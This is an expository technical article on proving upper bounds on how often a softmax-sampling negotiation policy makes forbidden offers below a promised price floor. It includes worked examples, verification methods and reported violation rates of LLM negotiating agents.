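# Proving limits on the offers of a neural network that chooses at random

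## Why random choice changes what a neural network can promise

A bargaining commitment is a promise that limits the promiser's own later moves in a negotiation. A seller who promises "I will never sell below 80", for example, has set a floor of 80. People have long made such promises, but companies have more recently begun handing some of their negotiating to software. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) mentions that Walmart uses agents built on large language models (neural networks that produce text) to negotiate low-value contracts with thousands of suppliers. Unlike with a human negotiator, someone can work through a program's arithmetic and try to prove what it will and won't offer.

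Many neural networks choose their offers partly at random, using a rule that gives every possible offer some chance, including the forbidden ones, so no one can prove that such a network can never make a forbidden offer. The most anyone can prove is that forbidden offers are rare.

### What a commitment does

Suppose a seller's goods cost 50 to make and are worth 95 to a buyer. Any price between the two leaves both better off than no deal, so these figures alone don't determine the final price. If the buyer is certain that the seller will not go below 80, holding out for 70 is pointless, and the buyer's best move is to pay 80. The seller gains by giving up the freedom to accept less. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, credit the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with the view that sticking to a constraint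 is itself a strategic act.

This works only if the buyer is certain that the seller won't go below 80. If the buyer refuses 80 and turns to leave, the seller would rather take 70, for a profit of 20, than get nothing. The buyer can work that out too, so merely stating a floor does little to convince them. The seller is also tempted to go lower for a buyer who values the goods at 75, since a firm floor of 80 would lose a profitable sale. Ideally for the seller, the first buyer would believe the floor is firm and the second would be able to negotiate below it. People make such promises credible by making them costly or impossible to break, for example by signing a penalty clause or sending a sales clerk who has no authority to go lower.

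If a seller lets a program set prices and cannot replace it partway through the sale, a buyer who trusts a proof about the program no longer has to guess the seller's motives. How much this should reassure the buyer depends on what the proof establishes.

### From a situation to an offer

In machine learning, a policy is a function that turns a situation into an action. For a seller, the situation might include the round, the buyer's last bid and the stock on hand, and the action is a price or a reply to the bid. A deterministic policy returns a single action, while a probabilistic policy returns a probability for each possible action. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write π(s)(a) for the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s. In each situation, the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1.

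When the policy is a neural network, its last layer produces one raw score for each action. These scores are the logits, z(s, a), and they can be any real numbers, negative ones included. Softmax is the rule that turns them into probabilities:

π(s)(a) = e^(z(s, a)/T) ÷ Σ e^(z(s, b)/T)

The sum runs over every action b, so the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, a positive number that divides every logit before the exponential. Low temperatures concentrate probability on the action with the highest logit. The sampler is the code that computes these probabilities and then draws one action.

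Consider a seller that may offer 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100 and has promised a floor of 80. Suppose that in one situation the network gives these five prices the logits −7.5, −5.5, 3, 4 and 2. At T = 1 the exponentials are about 0.0006, 0.0041, 20.09, 54.60 and 7.39, and their sum is 82.08. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives the probability of each offer. The seller offers 90 about 66.5% of the time, 80 about 24.5% and 100 about 9%, but it also offers 70 with probability 0.00005 and 60 with probability 0.000007. Either of these last two offers would break the promise, as would accepting a bid of 70, and all such actions count as forbidden offers. Their total probability here is about 1 in 17,700.

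The probability of offering 60 stays above zero however far training lowers its logit. Softmax divides the exponential of each logit by a finite sum, and the exponential of any finite number is positive, so the result is positive too. With a logit of −50, an offer of 60 would turn up less than once in 10²³ draws. This holds for exact arithmetic and for softmax on its own. A mask, which is a rule in the sampler that sets the probability of listed actions to exactly zero, can rule out the offer but brings complications of its own. Without a mask, the seller's "never below 80" has to become "below 80 with probability at most ε", and whoever makes the claim has to supply ε.

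### Why anyone wants a random policy

One reason the seller doesn't always offer the price with the highest logit is that random choice helps it learn. Many policies are trained by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and adjusting to the rewards that follow. A policy that always offered 90 in a given situation would never find out what 80 or 100 would have earned there. A random policy keeps trying the alternatives and can gradually shift probability towards the better ones. Bacci and Parker list this balance between exploring and exploiting first among their reasons for using probabilistic policies. They also mention cases in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

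The other reason to choose at random is to be unpredictable, which matters more in bargaining. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Any fixed choice loses to an opponent who knows it. The only safe play is to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. Sellers face a milder version of the problem. If a seller always drops the price from 100 to 90 after the second refusal, regular customers will soon learn to refuse twice.

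The seller has good reason to choose unpredictably among 80, 90 and 100, but no reason to offer 60 or 70, which are below its floor and forbidden. These offers have a small probability only because softmax gives some probability to every action on the list.

### What a proof covers that a test does not

Formal verification is a proof, usually done mostly by computer, that a program has a stated property for every input in a given set. For the pricing policy, that set is the input region, which contains all the situations where the seller claims the bound holds. Testing means running the program on some inputs and examining the outputs.

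The difference matters a lot when failures are rare. Suppose an auditor puts the seller above in the same situation 1,800 times and records the offers. A forbidden offer comes up about once in 17,700 draws, so there is a 90% chance that the auditor sees none. Even this assumes that the auditor tests the right situation. If the input region includes every possible bid, the logit for 70 may rise sharply at some odd combination of bid and round, and a test that skips that combination will miss the problem however long it runs.

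Bacci and Parker instead prove a bound on the probability of failure. They fix a number of steps k and a threshold, and ask whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps stays below the threshold from every possible starting state. Since there can be infinitely many states, they sort them into a finite number of groups. For each group, they compute the lowest and highest probability that the policy could give each action, then assume the worst values in those ranges. They prove that the resulting failure probability is never lower than the true one, which makes it a sound upper bound.

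A sound bound can err in only one direction, but the error can be any size. For example, "at most 1" is a sound bound on any probability, but it is useless to a buyer. Bacci and Parker had a less extreme version of this problem. When they built their groups naively, the bounds were too high to be useful, so they added a procedure that repeatedly splits groups where the uncertainty is greatest.

For the five-price seller, suppose that a verifier has proved the following limits on the logits, valid for every situation in the input region:

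| Offer | Lowest logit | Highest logit | Under a floor of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −9 | −6 | forbidden |
| 70 | −7 | −4 | forbidden |
| 80 | 2 | 4 | permitted |
| 90 | 3 | 5 | permitted |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | permitted |

The logits in the worked example fall in the middle of these ranges. The table is a much stronger result than the example because it covers situations nobody has tried. It covers nothing outside the region, though, so a buyer should want to know how the seller drew the boundary.

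The logit for 70 never rises above −4, and the logit for 90 never falls below 3. If the sampler always took the highest-scoring price, the table would be a complete proof that the seller never offers less than 80. Softmax sampling gives every price some probability, so the same proved ranges can only establish an upper bound, ε, on the probability of an offer below 80. A short calculation from the table gives ε.

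### How often negotiating agents cross their own limits

Most evidence on whether negotiating agents built on language models keep to their limits comes from testing. In three recent studies, researchers gave such agents a limit and counted how often the agents crossed it.

Zhang and colleagues had 13 models bargain over a single price against a simulated counterpart, for 1,800 episodes each. Every agent had a reservation price, the worst price it was allowed to offer or accept. Critical violations include crossing that price, making an offer outside the public price range, and making an invalid move, so the share of episodes with a broken price limit can be lower than the reported rate. Seven models had no violations. The other six had rates from 0.06% (one episode) to 2.06% for Qwen3.6-Plus, with Grok 4.20 at 1.50% and GLM-5.1 at 1.33%.

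In a third of the episodes, no price could suit both sides, and the right choice was to leave. According to the study's breakdown, all 37 of Qwen3.6-Plus's violations occurred in those episodes, where its violation rate against one type of counterpart was 10%. Zhang and colleagues also ran every model at temperature 0, where the sampler always picks the highest-scoring piece of text, so unlucky draws can't explain the failures. The highest-scoring text itself broke the limit, and when that happens an accurate ε is large.

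*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests something closer to the seller with a floor. Nine models bought from and sold to one another, and to copies of themselves, over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and real estate. The researchers instructed sellers not to go below wholesale cost and buyers not to exceed a budget, which was set at five different levels. Sellers closed below cost in 0.31% (o4-mini) to 7.91% (Qwen2.5-7B) of negotiations, and buyers closed above budget in 0.36% (GPT-4o-mini) to 11.76% (Qwen2.5-7B). These figures count only closed deals, so they leave out any forbidden price that a seller offered and the buyer turned down. Another language model read the dialogues to decide whether there was a deal and at what price, which may have added errors.

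Budget pressure also affected the results. No buyer overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price. When the buyer's budget was 20% below the seller's cost, Qwen2.5-7B sold at a loss almost 18.5% of the time.

Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba at a temperature of 1.0, which they describe as the default and a common choice in production. In the 2,160 negotiations (of 9,840) that gave the main figures for broken limits, each model bargained with a copy of itself over a quantity and a payment. Both sides had instructions to reject any contract that would lose them money. At least one side accepted such a contract in 0.0% of negotiations for the three flagship models, 0.6% for the middle tier and 19.2% for the oldest tier. Within the oldest tier, the rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, the only one of the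 three that can reason before it answers.

In 79% of the loss-making contracts, the buyer had agreed to pay more than the goods could be expected to earn. The buyer had to average over uncertain demand to work out its limit, whereas the seller only had to compare the payment with its costs. The losses therefore probably include both unlucky random choices and calculation errors, and a floor stated as a plain number should be easier to keep.

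The flagship models' clean record rests on 720 negotiations. In 1,440 more, Liang and Xu paired flagships from different companies and found three loss-making contracts, all with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the seller. GPT-4o-mini's record varies far more. It had no critical violations in 1,800 episodes in Zhang and colleagues' test, but it sold below cost in 1.79% of its negotiations in Zhu and colleagues' study, and more than a third of its negotiations in Liang and Xu's study ended in a loss for one side. Some of this variation must come from differences in the tasks and counting rules. GPT-4o-mini may also have avoided violations in Zhang and colleagues' test partly because it closed only 52% of the possible deals, which left it fewer chances to accept a bad one.

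## Writing the promise as a claim that can be proved

The studies of negotiating agents count different things as a broken limit. Zhu and colleagues looked only at deals that closed, while Zhang and colleagues also counted forbidden offers that nobody accepted. A tester can choose a definition after seeing the data, but anyone proving a bound has to choose one beforehand. "I will not go below 80" has several possible meanings, and a proof covers only the one written down.

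*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) builds a claim about a single decision from a network, a set of admissible inputs and a set of unsafe outputs. The claim is false if any admissible input leads to an unsafe output. In the survey's example, a robot with slightly inaccurate sensors has an obstacle straight ahead. For every sensor reading within the margin of error, the network's score for going forward must be below its best score for turning.

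That robot always takes the top-scoring action. For a policy that draws its action at random, the unsafe outputs are those that give the forbidden actions a combined probability above ε. The seller's claim becomes:

for every situation s in X, Σ π(s)(a) ≤ ε

Here X is the input region, and the sum runs over every action a in F(s), the list of actions forbidden in situation s. The seller still has to specify F, X and ε, and decide whether the limit applies to one decision or to many.

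### Listing the forbidden actions

If the seller with five prices can only name a price, F(s) is 60 and 70. Most negotiating programs can do more. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, each move contains a decision to offer, accept or reject, a price if the move is an offer, and a message in ordinary language. Rejecting a bid never breaks a floor, but accepting one does if the bid is below 80, so F(s) has to depend on the situation. If F(s) left out acceptance, a seller could prove a tiny ε for its offers and still sell everything at 70 by accepting low bids.

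This does happen. In 29 of the loss-making agreements that Liang and Xu found, the seller had accepted a payment below its costs.

The earlier table of logits has no row for acceptance, so it is complete only for a seller that closes a deal by offering the price the buyer bid, such as answering a bid of 80 with an offer of 80. A seller with a separate "accept" action needs a sixth row, giving the range of that logit over the situations where the bid is below 80.

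The claim also has to fit the form of the contract. If the contract sets a quantity and a total payment, as in Liang and Xu's study, a floor of 80 per unit forbids selling 10 units for 790. Free delivery or a later rebate can also take the real price below 80 while the stated price stays above it. Offers made in messages are harder to define. The simulated counterpart in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark responds to the price the agent commits to, but a real buyer may treat "I could probably do 70" as an offer. If the proof covers only the price field, the claim has to include that restriction.

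### Drawing the input region

Suppose the seller's region contains rounds 1 to 10, bids from 0.50 to 100 in steps of 0.50, and stock levels from 1 to 500. The proof then doesn't cover a bid of 100.50 or an eleventh round. In those situations the network could offer 60 with any probability up to 1, however small ε is.

A region drawn around past negotiations may miss situations that the policy will meet, because the policy partly determines which situations arise. A seller trained to hold out longer, for example, will reach later rounds than the old records contain. Marzari and colleagues give this influence as a reason why verifying such policies is harder than verifying a network that only classifies images.

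A safer region comes from the rules of the negotiation, such as a maximum number of rounds. The seller can also add code that passes anything outside the region to a person. Liang and Xu list escalation and human sign-off among the controls that surround real procurement systems. They left such controls out of their experiments to see how the models behaved without them.

If a network has a memory of earlier rounds, its next offer depends on that memory as well as on the current bid, so the region has to include every memory state that a real negotiation could produce. Marzari and colleagues point out that verifiers usually can't distinguish these states from impossible ones. Including the impossible ones keeps the bound sound but may make it too high to be useful.

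### Choosing the unit

"At most 1 in 1,000" could refer to one decision, one negotiation or everything the seller does before someone replaces it. A seller that makes six offers in each of 500 negotiations makes 3,000 decisions. If each decision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a forbidden offer, the seller will make three forbidden offers on average. If the limit of 1 in 1,000 covers all 3,000 decisions together, the chance that the seller makes none is at least 99.9%.

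Published violation rates also depend on whether they are calculated per negotiation or per round. Zhang and colleagues count a negotiation once, however many violations it contains. Liang and Xu also report rates per negotiation. Their 9,840 negotiations contain 31,592 rounds, so dividing the same failures by rounds would give a rate about three times lower.

Claims about a single decision are the easiest to prove, and according to Marzari and colleagues they have the most mature tools. A proof about a whole negotiation must also account for the buyer's replies, either by modelling them or by allowing for every possible reply. A claim about a single decision needs no assumption about the buyer beyond the input region, and the seller can convert it into a lifetime bound with separate arithmetic.

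### Four meanings of "probabilistic verification"

Researchers use the phrase "probabilistic verification" for at least four problems, which differ in what is random.

| What is random | What the probability measures |
|---|---|
| The action | How often the sampler draws a forbidden action in one fixed situation |
| The inputs | How often the network meets a situation in which it fails |
| The weights | How often a randomly drawn version of the network fails |
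| The tests | How often the testing procedure leads to a wrong conclusion |

The seller's promise concerns random actions, which Bacci and Parker study. Once the situation is fixed, the logits are fixed too, so the sampler is the only source of randomness.

A claim about probability can apply to a network that makes no random choices, if its inputs are random. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, use the example of a network that decides whom to hire. They ask whether disadvantaged applicants get a "yes" at least, say, 80% as often as advantaged ones. The same applicant always gets the same answer, so the probability comes entirely from who applies.

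Random weights arise in Bayesian neural networks, where training produces a probability distribution over the network's internal numbers instead of one fixed set. What can be guaranteed depends on how often someone draws a new set. Suppose a seller has 1,000 versions of its network, and each version always makes a forbidden offer of 70 at one combination of round and bid, different for every version. If the seller picks a version afresh for each decision, the chance of a forbidden offer is at most 1 in 1,000 at any combination. If it keeps one version, some combination always breaks the promise, and a buyer who finds it can use it repeatedly. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) draws the same distinction between a guarantee for each input separately and a guarantee that one draw of the weights is safe on all inputs. It uses the first, weaker guarantee because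 people normally use Bayesian networks by averaging over many draws.

Random tests produce conclusions with two numbers, such as "with 99% confidence, the probability is at most 1 in 1,000". The 99% describes the testing procedure, and the 1 in 1,000 describes the seller. Boetius and colleagues call such methods "probably sound". They are attractive because they are fast. In a comparison that Marzari and colleagues report, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the inputs on which a benchmark network fails, while a sampling method mapped about 90% of them in 0.65 seconds, with an error of 0.02%.

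### Proving a bound under random inputs

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) verifies networks that always return the same output for the same input, but whose inputs carry random noise with a known bell-shaped distribution. The method divides the input space into boxes and uses an existing verifier, CROWN, to look for boxes where every point is safe or every point is unsafe, leaving the rest undecided.

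Since the distribution is known, a standard formula gives the probability that an input lands in a given box. Adding up the probabilities of the safe boxes gives a lower bound on the probability of a safe output, and subtracting those of the unsafe boxes from 1 gives an upper bound. The algorithm then splits the most probable undecided box and repeats. It uses random samples to decide where to cut, but CROWN checks every resulting box, so the final interval is proven rather than statistically estimated.

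On one network for avoiding aircraft collisions, Li and colleagues proved in 47 seconds that the probability of a safe output lies between 0.9847 and 1. An earlier tool took 316 seconds and proved only a range of 0.9337 to 0.9972, and plain repeated halving had not finished after two hours. Results were much weaker for a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs instead of five, where the gap between the bounds ranged from 0.08 to 0.65. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the computation can still grow steeply with the number of inputs. Even the 0.9847 bound would not support a failure limit of 1 in 1,000, because it allows failure on up to 1.5% of inputs.

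### Why an average is not enough

A bound under random inputs is an average over situations, so it can be small even if the seller is practically certain to break its promise in one of them.

Suppose a second seller has the same five prices but no proved limits on its logits. Ignoring stock, its region has 2,000 equally common situations, one for each combination of 10 rounds and 200 possible bids. In 1,999 of them, the logits match the worked example, so the probability of a forbidden offer is 1 in 17,700. But in round 7, after a bid of 61.50, the logit for the forbidden price of 70 jumps to 30, so the seller would choose a permitted price less than once in 100 billion draws.

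Averaged over the 2,000 situations, the probability of a forbidden offer is about 1 in 1,800, so the claim "below 80 with probability at most 1 in 1,000" is true on average. But a buyer who bids 61.50 in round 7 will get the goods for 70 every time. The average describes buyers who don't know about this weakness, and a buyer who does know about it has no reason to bid as they do.

Zhu and colleagues found something similar in tests. The model o4-mini kept to its limits at every budget level except the lowest, where the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost and o4-mini sometimes sold at a loss. Any buyer can pretend to have a budget that low.

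The measured violation rate also depends on the mix of test cases. In Zhang and colleagues' study, all of Qwen3.6-Plus's violations came from the one-third of negotiations in which no price suited both sides. A test without those cases would have found no violations, and a test with only those cases would have found triple the rate.

Average-case claims make sense when nobody chooses the inputs to influence the outcome, as with sensor noise. But a buyer chooses its bids and often how long to keep bargaining, so the seller needs a bound that holds for every bid and every round. Marzari and colleagues likewise note that verification with strategic opponents has to account for worst-case behaviour.

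### A general form for these claims

Berrada and colleagues set out a general form in 2021 that covers both average-case and worst-case claims. It has a network φ that may itself be random, a set P₀ of probability distributions over inputs, and a function ψ that turns the distribution of the network's outputs into a single number. The claim is:

for every p₀ in P₀, ψ(φ(p₀)) ≤ 0

To express the seller's promise, let each distribution in P₀ put all its probability on one situation in the input region, and let ψ be the total probability of the forbidden actions minus ε. Then ψ is at most zero for every distribution in P₀ exactly when the forbidden actions' total probability is at most ε in every situation in the region. If the seller can also accept bids, the list of forbidden actions changes at a bid of 80, so the seller splits the region there and proves the promise separately for each part.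 One of Berrada and colleagues' examples has almost the same form. It requires that, for an unfamiliar image, the average softmax probability of any label not exceed a chosen threshold.

Replacing P₀ with a single distribution over situations turns this into an average-case claim. A useful claim between the two would let each distribution in P₀ fix the round and the bid while stock varies as it normally does. This gives a worst case over what the buyer controls and an average over stock. The average doesn't protect against a buyer who can see the stock level and wait for a convenient moment.

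Checking every distribution directly is usually impossible, so Berrada and colleagues compute an upper bound on ψ. If the bound is at most zero, the claim holds. They tighten the bound with what they call functional multipliers, which they illustrate with a small calculation.

A random number X₀ lies between −1 and 1, with mean 0 and variance 1. A second number, X₁, follows a bell curve centred on X₀² and cut off to stay between 0 and 1. We want an upper bound on the average of e^(−X₁). The crude method uses the worst case, X₁ = 0, which gives a bound of 1 even though X₁ is rarely close to 0.

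A functional multiplier is a function λ that the method subtracts from e^(−X₁) and then adds back. The average of e^(−X₁) therefore equals the average of e^(−X₁) − λ(X₁) plus the average of λ(X₁). The method replaces the first average with the worst case of e^(−X₁) − λ(X₁) and keeps the second. The total is a sound upper bound for any λ, so one can search for the λ that makes it lowest.

With λ(x) = −0.63x, the worst case of e^(−x) + 0.63x between 0 and 1 is about 1. The average of λ(X₁) is −0.63 times the mean of X₁. Berrada and colleagues take that mean to be 1, which gives a bound of about 1 − 0.63 = 0.37.

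The last step contains an error. The mean of X₁ would be 1 without the cut-off, but keeping X₁ between 0 and 1 lowers it to about 0.54. Also, e^(−x) is at least 0.37 on this range, so its average could equal 0.37 only if X₁ were always 1. With the correct mean, the same multiplier gives a bound of about 0.66, while the true value is about 0.61. This is still much tighter than the crude bound of 1, and the error doesn't affect the theorem.

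The gains were uneven on real networks. Berrada and colleagues tested image classifiers that randomly switch off some of their units, and measured how well the softmax values separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. A perfect score is 100%, and guessing scores 50%. For their largest network, the older method could guarantee only 0%, while their method guaranteed 29.5%, which is still below the score for guessing.

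They also warn that the method needs random quantities with a limited range, and that a wrong model of the uncertainty can make a system look more reliable than it is. A seller who proves an average-case bound from a guess about buyers' bids runs the same risk. The five-price seller avoids it by fixing the weights and proving a bound for every situation, which leaves the sampler as the only source of chance.

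### The complete claim

Changing the temperature changes every probability, and retraining changes the logits, so the claim also has to identify the exact network and sampler. For the five-price seller, it would name one saved set of weights, a temperature of 1 with no truncation or masks, the region described above, the forbidden offers 60 and 70, and a single decision as the unit. Only ε is still missing. In general form, with the italic parts to be filled in, the claim reads:

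> For every situation in *the input region*, the policy made up of *these exact weights* and *this sampler, with its temperature, truncation and masks*, takes an action from *the list of forbidden actions* with probability at most *ε* per *decision, negotiation or lifetime of n decisions*. The probability is over *the sampler's draws and any other named source of chance*. The evidence is *a proof, or a test with a stated confidence and a stated distribution of situations*.

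## Bounding the probability of a forbidden offer at one decision

The seller's claim still needs a value for ε. For the region described so far, the seller could find the smallest valid ε without verification software. Ten rounds, 200 bids and 500 stock levels make one million situations. A computer can run a small pricing network on all of them and add up the probabilities of 60 and 70 in each. The largest total is the exact worst case, so it is the smallest valid ε.

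This stops working when the network has more inputs. If it also reads the buyer's last ten bids, there are more than 10²³ possible bid histories, so the seller needs a calculation that covers many situations at once. The standard approach is to prove limits on the logits and convert them into a limit on the probability.

### Getting limits on the logits

In many networks, each hidden unit is a ReLU unit, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the seller knew which units had positive sums, the seller could write each logit as a linear function of the situation and find its highest value by solving a linear program, which is routine.

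Mixed-integer linear programming treats each unit's state as an unknown that can only be 0 or 1. For a unit with weighted sum v and output y, Bacci and Parker use such an unknown, b, and a large constant M:

0 ≤ y − v ≤ M × b  and  0 ≤ y ≤ M × (1 − b)

These constraints force y to equal v when b is 0 and to equal 0 when b is 1. M must be larger than any value the unit can reach in the region. If M is too small, the constraints exclude real situations and the resulting limit may be wrong.

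The solver then looks for the highest or lowest value of one logit over all situations and all combinations of 0s and 1s. Bacci and Parker solve two such problems per action, which would make ten for the five prices. The seller needs only five, which find the highest logits for 60 and 70 and the lowest for 80, 90 and 100.

If the solver finishes, its answers are exact for the region it was given. In that region, stock, bids and rounds are usually continuous, so it includes impossible situations such as round 3.7. The limits are still valid but may be wider than necessary.

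The solver may not finish, because each extra unit doubles the number of combinations. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that this kind of problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker) says that existing methods, including Bacci and Parker's, do not scale well to policies with many layers and units.

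Linear relaxation is faster but less precise. It replaces each unit's bent line with a region bounded by straight lines. Suppose a unit's sum, v, lies between −2 and 2. The relaxation allows any output that is at least 0, at least v, and at most (v + 2)/2. When v is 0, the real output is 0, but the relaxation allows anything from 0 to 1. The region includes every real output, so the logit limits remain sound, but the slack accumulates from layer to layer. CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues used on their boxes, similarly gives each unit one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound.

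### From logit limits to ε

Let A be the sum of the exponentials of the forbidden logits, each divided by T, and let B be the same sum for the permitted ones. The probability of a forbidden offer is:

p = A ÷ (A + B)

The probability p of a forbidden offer rises whenever a forbidden logit rises and falls whenever a permitted logit rises. So p cannot exceed its value when every forbidden logit is at its upper limit and every permitted logit is at its lower limit.

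For the five-price seller at T = 1, the proved limits give:

- A = e^(−6) + e^(−4) = 0.00248 + 0.01832 = 0.02079
- B = e^2 + e^3 + e^1 = 7.389 + 20.086 + 2.718 = 30.193
- p ≤ 0.02079 ÷ 30.214 ≈ 0.000688

This bound is about 1 in 1,450. It is roughly 12 times the probability in the worked example because it has to cover every situation in the region. The unrounded figure is 0.0006882, so a seller who publishes ε should round it up, say to 0.0007. If the seller rounded down, the published bound would be slightly lower than the one proved.

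A seller could also bound the probabilities of 60 and 70 separately and add them. This makes almost no difference here, since the permitted prices dominate both sums. But when forbidden actions are numerous or likely, the separate bounds can add up to more than 1, while the combined formula never exceeds 1.

### The same condition written in logits

Verifiers work most easily with linear functions, and softmax isn't one. A little algebra removes it. Starting from p ≤ ε:

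- A ≤ ε × (A + B)
- A × (1 − ε) ≤ ε × B
- A ÷ B ≤ ε ÷ (1 − ε)
- ln A − ln B ≤ ln(ε ÷ (1 − ε))

Each line is equivalent to the one before, so the last line is equivalent to the seller's promise. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials, such as ln A, is called a log-sum-exp. The promise therefore holds if, in every situation, the log-sum-exp of the forbidden logits minus that of the permitted logits is below a fixed number.

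With the limits in the table, ln A is −3.87 and ln B is 3.41, so their difference is −7.28. For ε = 0.001 the difference must be at most −6.91, so the seller has a proof. For ε = 0.0005 it must be at most −7.60, so the proof fails.

### A test for ordinary verifiers

A simpler test uses only the logit margin, m, the proved gap between the logit of some permitted action and the highest forbidden logit. Write |F| for the number of forbidden actions. A is at most |F| times its largest term, and B is at least as large as the term for the chosen permitted action, so:

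p < A ÷ B ≤ |F| × e^(−m/T)

The right-hand side is at most ε whenever

m ≥ T × ln(|F| ÷ ε)

For two forbidden prices at T = 1, an ε of one in a thousand requires a margin of about 7.6, and an ε of one in a million requires about 14.5. Each tenfold reduction in ε adds about 2.3 to the margin.

An ordinary verifier can check this condition because the condition only compares logits. With 90 as the permitted price, the verifier must show that z(s, 90) − z(s, 60) and z(s, 90) − z(s, 70) are both at least 14.5 throughout the region. Each difference is one more linear function at the end of the network. Wei and colleagues observe that most verification research has dealt with properties of the scores before softmax, so many tools are available. The seller's test has the same form as the robot claim in Marzari and colleagues' survey, with a required margin of 14.5 added.

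Because the best permitted price may change from one situation to another, the verifier can look for a situation in which some forbidden logit comes within 14.5 of all three permitted logits. If there is none, the test holds everywhere.

This simplicity makes the test stricter than necessary. The lowest logit for 90 is 3 and the highest forbidden logit is −4, so the margin is at least 7. With that margin, the test gives a bound of 0.00182, more than twice the 0.000688 from the full formula. The seller can therefore prove a limit of 1 in 1,000 with the full formula but not with the margin test.

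If m is the gap to the highest permitted logit, the test overstates the ratio A ÷ B in any one situation by a factor of at most the number of forbidden actions times the number of permitted ones. With two forbidden actions and three permitted ones, that is a factor of 6, or about 1.8 in the margin. But a seller that can name any price in whole cents from 0.00 to 100.00 has 8,000 forbidden prices and 2,001 permitted ones. The margin it needs for a bound of one in a million grows only to 22.8, yet the test could overstate A ÷ B by a factor of up to 16 million. For long price lists, the full log-sum-exp condition is worth the extra work.

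### What separate limits leave out

The 0.000688 bound assumes that all five logits reach their worst values in the same situation. Such a situation may not exist, because all the logits depend on the same hidden units and tend to move together.

Suppose the logits depend only on stock, through a number c that rises steadily from −1 when there is one unit in stock to 1 when there are 500:

| Offer | Logit |
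|---|---|
| 60 | −7.5 + 1.5c |
| 70 | −5.5 + 1.5c |
| 80 | 3 + c |
| 90 | 4 + c |
| 100 | 2 + c |

These formulas produce exactly the ranges proved earlier. As stock rises, the permitted and forbidden logits both rise, so most of the change cancels. The probability of a forbidden offer is highest at a stock of 500, where it is about 0.0000932. The bound from separate ranges is more than seven times higher, even though every range is exact.

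A verifier can account for the dependence between logits by bounding their differences directly. The gap between the logits for 90 and 70 is 9.5 − 0.5c, which is never less than 9, although the separate ranges guarantee only 7. A margin of 9 gives a bound of 0.000247. In this example, even the crude margin test gives a tighter bound when applied to logit differences than the full softmax formula does when applied to separate ranges.

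Wei and colleagues give a formula that uses all the gaps. They divide the top and bottom of softmax by the exponential of the action's own logit, which at T = 1 gives:

π(s)(a) = 1 ÷ (1 + Σ e^(z(s, b) − z(s, a)))

The sum runs over every other action b. Putting the smallest possible value of each difference into this formula gives a sound upper bound. For the price of 70, the smallest differences with 80, 90 and 100 are 8, 9 and 7, and for 60 they are 10, 11 and 9. The calculation leaves out the difference between the two forbidden prices, which can only raise the bound. Adding the results for 60 and 70 gives 0.0000932, which matches the true worst case to three significant figures.

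The match is so close because all six gaps are smallest at the same stock level. In a real network, the gaps are usually smallest in different situations, and the formula then combines those separate worst cases, as the separate ranges did. The formula also requires a proved gap for every pair of a forbidden and a permitted price, which means six gaps here and 16 million for the seller that prices in cents.

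### Curved bounds on softmax

Wei and colleagues' main contribution is a set of bounds that change with the logits instead of being fixed for the whole region. A solver can reliably find the highest point of a concave function, which curves downwards like a hill with a single peak. They therefore look for concave functions that are never below the softmax probability, and convex functions, which curve upwards, that are never above it.

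Their tightest upper bound is based on writing a softmax probability as e^r, where r is minus the log-sum-exp of the gaps and is concave. Over a known range of r, the curve e^r lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. Substituting r into the equation of that line gives a concave upper bound on the probability.

If a seller has only two prices and their logits differ by at most 2, each price has a probability between 0.119 and 0.881. When the logits are equal, the true probability is 0.5 and r is −0.693. The line runs from 0.119 at r = −2.127 to 0.881 at r = −0.127, so it gives an upper bound of 0.665 at r = −0.693. An older straight-line bound gives 0.912 there, which is looser than the constant bound of 0.881.

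The weakness of the older bound matters especially for rare offers. Wei and colleagues compared the bounds on artificial logit ranges, with 100 ranges per setting and 1,000 random points in each. For outputs that tended to have a low probability, the gap between the older bound and the true value was at least ten times as large as for the plain constant bound. The log-sum-exp bound roughly halved the gap left by another curved bound they derived, and they prove that the log-sum-exp bound is never the looser of the two.

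The same idea applies to the five-price seller's condition, ln A − ln B. The term −ln B is already concave, but ln A is a log-sum-exp, which is convex. Wei and colleagues replace each exponential in a log-sum-exp with the straight line between its values at the ends of the logit's range. The logarithm of the resulting linear function is concave, so the solver can maximize the resulting expression over all situations at once, keeping the links between the logits.

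| Method for the stock-driven seller | Bound |
|---|---|
| Margin of 7, from separate ranges | 0.00182 |
| Separate ranges in the full formula | 0.000688 |
| Margin of 9, proved directly | 0.000247 |
| Straight lines for the forbidden exponentials | 0.000134 |
| All six gaps between forbidden and permitted prices | 0.0000932 |
| True worst case | 0.0000932 |

A seller with one network and softmax only at the end can often avoid bounding softmax, because the log-sum-exp condition is exact. This doesn't work if the seller averages the probabilities from several networks, because no single set of logit sums then determines the answer. The condition also doesn't remove softmax inside a network. Transformers, the design behind most language models, use softmax in their attention layers to weight the parts of the input.

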